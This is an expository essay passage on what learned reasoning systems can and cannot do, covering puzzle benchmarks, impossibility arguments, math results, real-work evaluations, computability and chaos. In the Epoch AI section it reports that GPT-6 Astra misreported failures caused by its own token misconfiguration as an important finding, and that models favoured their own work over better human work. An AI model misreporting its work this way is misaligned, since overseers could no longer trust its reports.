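| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
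| Checkers Jumping | Swap n red and n blue pieces on a line by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents across a river; no actor may be near another's agent unless their own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into given stacks | depends on the arrangement | 4 to 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1, depending on its settings |

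The reasoning models were OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and all models solved almost none of the large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Supplying the solution method did not help on the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

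Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. At a constant rate of one error every 40 moves on average, the model would have solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time. It almost always solved it.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote, objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a two-person boat can carry at most three pairs across safely, a three-person boat can carry at most five, and a boat for four or more can carry any number. The Apple team had used a three-person boat in puzzles with six or more pairs and counted every answer to them as a failure.

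Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short on purpose. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, although he ran only a few trials.

The Apple team then dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but their main findings still hold. The models failed even the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat, which can be solved. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula showing that this puzzle has at most 128 arrangements of people and boat, so a simple symbolic search would solve it at once. Lawsen calculated that a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and he acknowledged that the models collapsed well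 before that. Stopping early also doesn't explain a wrong move at move 40.

His programming test shows that the models could write the method as a program, but not that they could carry it out move by move. For most practical purposes, a correct program is enough. Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs because they wanted to test the models' own step-by-step reasoning. They showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 executed long procedures unreliably, but results from a handful of models cannot establish a fundamental barrier.

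### A million moves without an error

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) looked for the cause of the collapse. It asked models for only the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and labelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed again, in a pattern that fits small random errors building up. The Apple team had found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose the most probable token, so if small errors are responsible, they must arise in the network's calculations and not just in the random choice of tokens.

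Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, to solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system gave the model a new prompt containing only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and kept asking until one answer had appeared three more times than any other.

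If each vote is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right answer wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of getting a million moves right is about 99.9 percent. Without voting, it would be practically zero. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they nearly were. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong both times. However, one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting.

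When Meyerson and colleagues added disks, the error rate per move stayed about the same. This suggests that much of the trouble in Apple's test came from the growing record of earlier moves and reasoning. *LEAD* (2026), which uses two of the same puzzles, also describes running each step in isolation as a way to stop errors from accumulating through that record.

The million-move run tests only execution, because people chose the strategy and divided the task into steps. An ordinary program also stored the position and counted the votes, so the system combined a learned part with a symbolic one. But the run does show that an unreliable model can be part of a reliable long process.

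Later models also did better on their own. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at block-stacking problems, and that Gemini 3 Pro still did well when the researchers disguised the problem. By late 2026, three of the models in Lee's room-swapping test tracked 1,000 swaps without an error. That is several times the number of moves at which the Apple team's models had failed on the Tower of Hanoi.

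### Dr. Ingenia's task

Some researchers claim to have shown that learning cannot succeed even in principle. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues write that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions.

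Dr. Ingenia can collect examples of situations and how people behave in them. The task is to find a program of limited length that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours suit a situation, a random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time, so the program has to do somewhat better than 1 percent. According to the theorem, no fast method can find such a program.

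The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We are given examples with yes-or-no labels and promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to determine which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, we could solve the problem quickly by running her method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. But complexity theorists have strong reasons to believe that no fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

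*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. The informal version is about examples of human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Such sources include cryptographic codes designed to be unpredictable, and a method could fail on those codes but still work on human behaviour.

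The reasoning of van Rooij and colleagues would also prove that no network can learn to classify the photographs in the contest that Krizhevsky's network won in 2012, and even that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones. They therefore proved only that no fast method can learn from every possible source, which computer scientists had known in some form since the 1980s. To show that human behaviour is too hard to learn, they would need a precise mathematical description of it and a proof that it contains the hard cases.

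Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has proved the opposite either. Even a sound theorem about imitating people would not cover every learned system. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play Go without any human games.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

Another impossibility claim concerns syllogisms, the two-premise arguments that Aristotle studied. One example is "Some Greeks are rich; no philosophers are rich; therefore some Greeks are not philosophers". Syllogisms have 256 forms, of which 24 are valid. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) says that a system reasons at the symbolic level only if it recognises every valid argument and can construct a counterexample to every invalid one, including on unfamiliar inputs.

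They tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms with four kinds of wording and checked its explanations as well as its verdicts.

| Terms in the argument | Right verdict | Right verdict and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary words | 99.6% | 93.4% |
| Double words | 99.6% | 91.4% |
| Single letters | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| Long random strings | 100% | 90.2% |

With random strings, GPT-5 gave the right verdict every time but a wrong explanation for 25 of the 256 forms. A perfect score on verdicts therefore does not show that a model can justify them.

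Dong and colleagues also tested Euler Net, a network that takes premises as pictures of overlapping circles. Its accuracy was 99.8 percent on pictures like those in its training data, but only 56 percent on randomly drawn circles. Repeated training on its own mistakes raised the latter figure to 97.8 percent. Even then, it completed some half-circles into full circles and drew conclusions from them, so an unfamiliar kind of picture could still cause errors.

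These experiments show that a high score can hide errors, but the broader claim of impossibility depends on weaker arguments. One concerns the inference "All A are B, all B are C, therefore … A are C", which can correctly continue with either "all" or "some". A language model's next-word probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so it cannot give both words 100 percent. But this does not prevent the model from recognising that both conclusions are valid, because it can assess them one at a time or write both.

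Dong and colleagues also argue that training stops at 100 percent accuracy and so can never get from right answers to right reasoning. But training usually minimises an error that can keep falling after every verdict is right. In the Tweety example, the neuron's error kept falling long after its verdicts on penguins and robins were right. Developers can train models on explanations as well as verdicts.

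Dong and colleagues prefer an alternative that does not learn from data. A follow-up, *Non-Zero Radius* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026), describes a network that represents each term as a sphere. To test an argument, the network tries to arrange the spheres so that the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and it accepts the argument only if it finds no such arrangement. It moves the spheres according to a map supplied by its designers, who guarantee that it finds a counterexample whenever one exists. A network can therefore contain an exact rule for syllogisms, although this one got the rule from its designers rather than from training.

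## How learned systems have done on reasoning tests

Researchers, some of them critics, have repeatedly named tasks they expected learned systems to keep failing. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) argued that language models never learn the procedure for multiplication, however much data they train on. In 2024, the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues wrote that language models cannot plan by themselves.

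Some people who thought AI would go far also had low expectations. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback, gave AI an 8 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao expected FrontierMath, a new set of very hard problems, to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation expected before launching that test that machines would still need more actions than people to master an unfamiliar game.

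| Who and when | What they expected to stay hard | Early score | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marcus, 2023 | Multiplying long numbers | 85% on five-digit numbers | Up to 99% on nine-digit numbers (2024) |
| Kambhampati's group, 2024 | Planning how to stack blocks | About a third of problems | 97.8% (2024) |
| Christiano, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | None | Gold-medal score (2025), perfect score (2026) |
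| Tao, 2024 | FrontierMath | Under 2% | 98% on the hardest tier (2026) |
| ARC Prize, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | 95.8% (2026) |
| ARC Prize, 2026 | Learning new games in as few actions as people | Under 1% | Fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels (2026) |

The entry for ARC-AGI-2 is the weakest, since ARC Prize called the test hard for AI but did not forecast how long it would stay hard. The table also leaves out predicted failures that did occur, so it cannot show how reliable such predictions are.

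### Multiplying numbers and stacking blocks

Marcus was commenting on MathGLM, a model with 2 billion weights trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. MathGLM got 85 percent of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5 percent for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Marcus inferred that it relied on similarity to its training examples, since a calculator that follows the multiplication procedure is right every time. His example was 47,323 × 19,223 = 909,690,029, which takes 25 single-digit products and many carries by hand, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong.

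In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber got further with GPT-2 Small, which has about one-sixteenth as many weights. They first trained it to write out the intermediate steps, then gradually removed those steps from the training examples until the model gave the answer directly. It reached up to 99 percent accuracy in multiplying two nine-digit numbers, whereas standard training had not worked beyond four digits. The training method therefore explains much of the earlier failure. But a model that gets one product in a hundred wrong may not have learned the exact procedure, so the result does not settle Marcus's stronger claim.

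Kambhampati's group gave models a starting arrangement of blocks and a goal, and asked for a list of moves. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. The researchers then replaced words such as "stack" and "pick up" with unrelated ones, which leaves the logic unchanged, and GPT-4 solved almost none. This suggests that the model had relied on familiar wording.

In September 2024 Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. It solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. The group accepted that o1 was a large advance, but pointed out that its answers were not guaranteed to be correct and that it cost far more than a classical planner, which solved every problem in well under a second on average. Long plans also remained difficult, as the collapse on Apple's puzzles showed in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro has since done well on disguised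 problems.

### Grids and games without instructions

Solving an ARC-AGI-2 task means finding the hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. AlexNot attempted these tasks without a neural network. To make sure that people could solve them, the organisers had between two and ten members of the public try each task and kept only those that at least two of them solved (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A typical person may still not solve every task.

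When François Chollet and his colleagues introduced the test in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. By December the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize (2025). ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent in November 2026, and models from Anthropic and Google at over 93 percent. The organisers keep the tasks used for these scores private, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain them.

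ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid and some controls but isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning. One game has coloured mechanisms that the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate, and another is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

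Leading models scored under 1 percent at the launch. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent under the more favourable of two test set-ups. At its highest reasoning setting, it used on average 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected even successful machines to explore much more than people do.

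ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of general intelligence, and said so before any model had done well. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect, which is true of few problems outside games.

### FrontierMath and open problems

Epoch AI commissioned several hundred new problems from mathematicians for its FrontierMath test. Each has a definite answer that a program can check, such as a large whole number, and guessing is almost useless. The hardest part, Tier 4, has about 50 problems that could take a specialist weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted only 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026.

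Somebody already knew the answer to every FrontierMath problem. During 2026, learned systems also settled questions that nobody had been able to answer.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about points on a plane that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős proposed that the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. A square grid of 100 points, spaced one unit apart, has 180 such pairs, or just under two per point, and Erdős knew that some other grids have more. The model found arrangements with more pairs than his conjecture allows. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the argument.

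In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the claim that P and NP differ. The claim concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 30-by-30 table, each is a sum of about 2.7 × 10³² terms. A shortcut gives the determinant in roughly 30³, or 27,000, steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Mathematicians had tried to prove this since the late 1970s.

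AI also solved some of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Bischoff mentions in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that in September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This was followed in November by an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that implies the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be.

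In work on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics, an OpenAI model produced a 1,147-page proof and a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. One half of the problem, the mass gap, was still open in late November. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version. A proof checker can establish that each step follows from earlier ones, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what physicists mean by the problem.

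Sometimes the system mainly translates a known proof into a form that a machine can check. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a human-led project to write the proof in Lean had begun in 2024 with funding for five years.

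### High-rank elliptic curves

Another record was broken in August 2026 with no apparent new mathematical idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions, such as x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The straight line that touches the curve at this point meets it again at another solution, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. Repeating such constructions gives infinitely many solutions, and on this curve every fractional solution comes from (3, 5) in this way. The curve therefore has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on.

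Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high. The record took 18 years to rise from 28 to 29. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find a curve of rank at least 30 and, three days later, one of rank at least 31. Bischoff writes that they used a relatively simple prompt, though both know the field well.

Epoch AI had listed finding a rank-30 elliptic curve as a challenge for AI, hoping that any solution would involve "a useful new idea". Its page *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* now marks the problem as solved by "human + AI". But *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported in November that all the new record curves rely on a technique from 2006. Noam Elkies, a Harvard mathematician, had found a geometric surface that yields high-rank curves when sliced the right way. Samuel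 Li, a chip engineer who studies number theory in his spare time, has since found several other useful surfaces.

Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves, and three of them had a rank of at least 32. The equation in the University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), credited to Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Li, has coefficients of 71 and 106 digits. Although such a curve is very hard to find, a computer can easily check the 32 starting points listed with it.

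Lewis Combes, who helped to find another of the three, told Quanta Magazine that he had half expected a new record every week after August, as a sign that someone had a general method, but that did not happen. His collaborator Blair Butler thinks that deciding whether ranks have a limit will take a new idea. This is weak evidence of a limit on what AI can do, because people do not have the idea either. But the episode does show that a system can break a long-standing record without the kind of insight that the record was supposed to test.

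### Work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. In the round described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Reviewers judged the results by the criteria they would use for an employee's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

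The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this does not mean 65 percent of the work is automated, because the models may have met the easier criteria, and the staff would have rejected or revised every result. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch AI's style.

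A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score almost the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

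Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and the criteria partly reflect the organisation's own preferences. But models also fall short on a wider range of paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as the professional who was paid for them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a rate of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5 percent for the best system when the index began.

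The models that failed these jobs were closely related to those that solved nearly all of FrontierMath. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that call for judgement. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt. A program can mark a numerical answer or a formal proof millions of times, but assessing whether a pilot experiment was worth running is hard to automate.

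The failures do not look permanent. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

### Text, code and proof checkers

A score does not reveal how a system reached its answers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that we lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. The discussion recalls a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. It tapped out answers with its hoof, but it was reacting to small movements that its questioners made without noticing. With AI, the help may come from the software around the network, which can play very different roles:

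- In text alone, the network writes all the reasoning, and the software only stores its words and feeds them back.
- With code, the network writes programs or calls existing ones, and the computer runs them exactly.
- With a proof checker, the network proposes formal steps, and the checker rejects any that do not follow.

The results on multiplication and block-stacking came from networks working in text alone. Epoch AI's usual set-up for FrontierMath lets models write and run Python programs, so those scores are for networks that can hand calculations and other work to a program. The 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with Lean versions, which establish that the proofs are correct but don't show whether Lean guided the search or only confirmed the result.

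In 2024 Google DeepMind used AlphaProof on the Olympiad's algebra and number theory problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, a newer version of AlphaGeometry, on its geometry problems. AlphaProof's network proposes proof steps in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks them. Suppose it has to prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even. It must find a whole number k such that the sum equals 2k. The checker rejects k = m × n but accepts k = m + n, because 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and the proof is complete. DeepMind trained AlphaProof on millions of problems, rewarding it for proofs that the checker accepted.

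| | DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems given as | Formal statements that people translated | The original English text |
| Proofs written in | Formal languages | Ordinary prose |
| Time | 19 seconds to three days per problem | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) |

Formal tools were thus unnecessary for olympiad problems a year after they had seemed essential. The 2025 models had the same problem text and time limit as the contestants. Neither model solved the sixth problem, a hard question about covering a grid with tiles. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had achieved perfect scores, as had only seven of the 666 human contestants.

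Proof checkers are very useful for long proofs. Experienced graders can read an olympiad solution of a few pages, but anyone reading 1,147 pages could easily miss a small error. But the checker could not have found these proofs by itself, because blindly trying formal steps leads to a combinatorial explosion.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 under one set-up and 70.3 percent under another. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 and 62.7 percent, respectively. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* uses the gap to question OpenAI's claims about the model. A harness is the software that controls which tools a model can use and what it remembers.

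The higher score came from a difference in memory, not from symbolic tools. In the standard harness, as ARC Prize defines it, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves the model's earlier hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an earlier model scored 7.8 percent on the official test because it lost its reasoning after every action.

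With its memory preserved, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every reasoning setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. In the standard harness, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent. The memory software contains no rules for the games, so the model had to discover them in both cases. The lower scores show that the model was not good at choosing what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should succeed in the standard harness too, and now reports both scores.

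A separate experiment did give GPT-6 Astra a place to run code. For the maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for the moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. Much smaller models benefit from the same approach. The winner of the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize was a small open model that plays each game by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026).

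Marcus sees such systems as support for his long-standing position. In *Math is hard* he wrote that a hybrid might work but that language models alone were stuck. In a 2025 essay he argued that models like o3 had improved partly by calling code interpreters, which are symbolic systems. He is right that the interpreters are symbolic, since people wrote the rules of Python and Lean and defined every symbol. A network that uses Python for a calculation has not done the calculation itself.

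His claim that language models alone were stuck has held up less well. The 2025 olympiad models worked entirely in prose, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 levels without running code. The code in the maze experiment also differs from an expert system in who designed it. People supplied the programming language, but the model decided that it needed a route-finder, chose what its symbols would stand for, and wrote the rules. Millidge's test classifies a system by whether human labour or machine optimisation built it, so that program counts as mostly learned, even though it runs like any symbolic program. Digital needed trained specialists to keep XCON's rules up to date, whereas GPT-6 Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game.

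## Limits that bind every reasoning machine

A model that writes its own tools, as GPT-6 Astra did for its maze game, still runs on a computer, and there are tasks no computer can do. This is true whether people wrote the program or training produced it.

### A program that contradicts its tester

To see why the halting problem has no solution, suppose someone had a tester that always predicted correctly whether a program would stop. We could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and does the following:

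1. It asks the tester whether that program stops when its input is its own text.
2. If the tester answers "it stops", Contrary runs forever.
3. If the tester answers "it runs forever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text as input, it runs forever if the tester answers that it stops, and it stops if the tester answers that it runs forever. The tester is wrong either way, so no tester can be right about every program.

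The proof depends only on the tester's answers, not on how it works, so a tester made of a trillion trained weights would fail too. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, also list Rice's theorem, which extends the result to other questions about what programs do. For example, no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever print the word "penguin". They conclude that such theorems rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. This conclusion holds for a method that has to work for all programs, but engineers can write a particular program so that they can prove what it will do.

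A halting tester could settle open problems in mathematics. For example, Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A short program can check these numbers in order and stop if it finds an exception, so the tester could settle the conjecture just by predicting whether the program stops.

### Gödel and the human mathematician

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof. Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and this paragraph uses a slightly later, stronger form of it. If a program can list a system's axioms, and the system includes basic arithmetic and never proves both a statement and its negation, then there is some statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove. The first condition is necessary because a system with every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would leave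 no such statement undecided, but no program could list its axioms.

A slightly weaker version follows from the halting problem. Suppose a system proved only true statements and settled every claim of the form "this program stops on this input". A computer could then check all possible proofs in order until it found one that settled the claim, so it would be a halting tester.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates minds from machines. Gödel's method produces, for each system, a statement that amounts to "this system does not prove this statement". A consistent machine cannot prove its own Gödel statement. Lucas argued that a person can still see that the statement is true, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

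But a person can see that the statement is true only by assuming that the system is consistent, and the machine can also prove "if this system is consistent, the statement is true". For a system as complicated as a mathematician's reasoning, nobody knows how to check that assumption. People have similar blind spots. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can assert without contradiction.

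Turing had already given another answer. The argument requires a machine that never makes errors, and "this is not a requirement for intelligence", as *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes him. The physicist Roger Penrose later revived Lucas's argument. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he concluded that mathematicians do not rely on a "knowably sound" method. Even if that is true, mathematicians may still follow a mechanical method whose soundness they cannot know.

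People have no general method for solving the halting problem either. They work on particular cases. In 2024, for example, an online group proved which Turing machines with five states and two symbols eventually stop when started on a blank tape. The slowest of these takes 47,176,870 steps to stop.

### If P and NP differ

If P ≠ NP, which is still unproved, no program can solve every case of an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time. This limit would apply to learned systems too, including transformers that write out polynomially many steps. Developers might try to get around the limit by training a separate network for each problem size, with larger networks for larger problems. Ruling that out requires a somewhat stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

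Neither conjecture rules out excellent results on the cases people care about. Bellman's method for the travelling salesman problem is infeasible for 60 cities, but in 2006 researchers used the Concorde program to find a shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and prove that no tour was shorter. The computation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many processors. Concorde has the same exponential worst case as other exact methods, but it used the geometry of the problem to rule out huge numbers of tours at once. A learned system might discover such shortcuts itself.

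### Planets and thunderstorms

Other limits come from a lack of information. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially, so even a perfect reasoner with the right equations needs extremely precise measurements to forecast far ahead.

The planets are a clear example. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, reports that errors in their positions grow about tenfold every 10 million years:

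error after T million years = error today × 10^(T/10).

Suppose we know the Earth's position to within 15 metres. After 10 million years, the error in our prediction is 150 metres. After 100 million years it is 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so we can't predict where on its orbit the Earth will be.

| Error in the Earth's position today | Time until the error reaches 150 million km |
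| --- | --- |
| 15 metres | 100 million years |
| 1.5 metres | 110 million years |
| 15 centimetres | 120 million years |
| 0.15 nanometres (about the width of an atom) | 210 million years |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by 10 million years. Forecasting the Earth's position 5 billion years ahead, near the end of the Sun's life, would take measurements 10⁴⁹⁰ times better than those in the first row. Simulations can still show what might happen by then, and Laskar reports that some end with planets colliding.

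In weather forecasting, better measurements bring diminishing returns. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, estimated that small errors double in about two and a half days. But repeatedly halving the errors in today's observations would not extend forecasts by that long each time, because errors in features such as thunderstorms double in hours or less, and after a day or so they cause errors in the large weather patterns. If, for illustration, the first halving added three days and each later one added half as much as the one before, even infinitely many halvings would add only six days.

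Zhang and Emanuel (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, put the useful range of forecasts at about 10 days and estimated that reducing the initial errors tenfold would extend it by up to five days. Slides from ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, put the current range at 8.5 days and the limit at 13.

Learned weather models have raised doubts about these figures. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts by GraphCast, a neural network, until the forecasts fitted the weather that had actually followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86 percent, and some skill remained after 33 days. Forecasters cannot make these adjustments in advance because they do not yet know the outcome. The adjusted conditions reduced the error of a second network, Pangu-Weather,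 by at most 21 percent. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) found that adjusting GraphCast's weights helped about as much as adjusting the starting conditions. Some of the original gain therefore probably came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors. The results weaken the case for a fixed two-week limit, but they do not give forecasters a way to predict beyond it.

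Learned weather models now rival the best physics-based ones after training on about 40 years of data. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate was badly wrong because it assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today, whereas a network learns how weather changes and can apply what it learned in one region to another.

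Hassanzadeh and colleagues think coarse training data also help, because they leave out the small, fast features whose errors grow quickest. Pangu-Weather's forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days when it runs in 24-hour steps, but only 2.0 days in one-hour steps. Taking 24 times as many steps also gives errors more chances to build up, but the researchers found the same pattern in a simplified system where they could control which scales the training data included. They still conclude that no network design can replace information missing from the data.

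### Missing data and slow experiments

Sometimes the missing information cannot be recovered. Suppose a spy intercepts a three-letter word in which the sender has shifted each letter a random number of places along the alphabet. One set of shifts would mean that the word was CAT, another that it was DOG, and all 17,576 sets are equally likely. Even the most intelligent spy could learn nothing from the intercepted letters about which word it was. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the general case, in which different causes produce the same data and collecting more data of the same kind cannot help tell them apart.

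An experiment can supply only a limited amount of new information. A yes-or-no result is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the possible explanations, so it takes at least ten results to be sure of finding the right one among 1,000. Random variation increases the number of observations needed. Estimating a treatment's success rate to within about one percentage point takes roughly 10,000 patients if the rate is near 50 percent, and halving that margin takes roughly 40,000. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum essay, argues that there are probably mathematical limits on how fast anything can learn.

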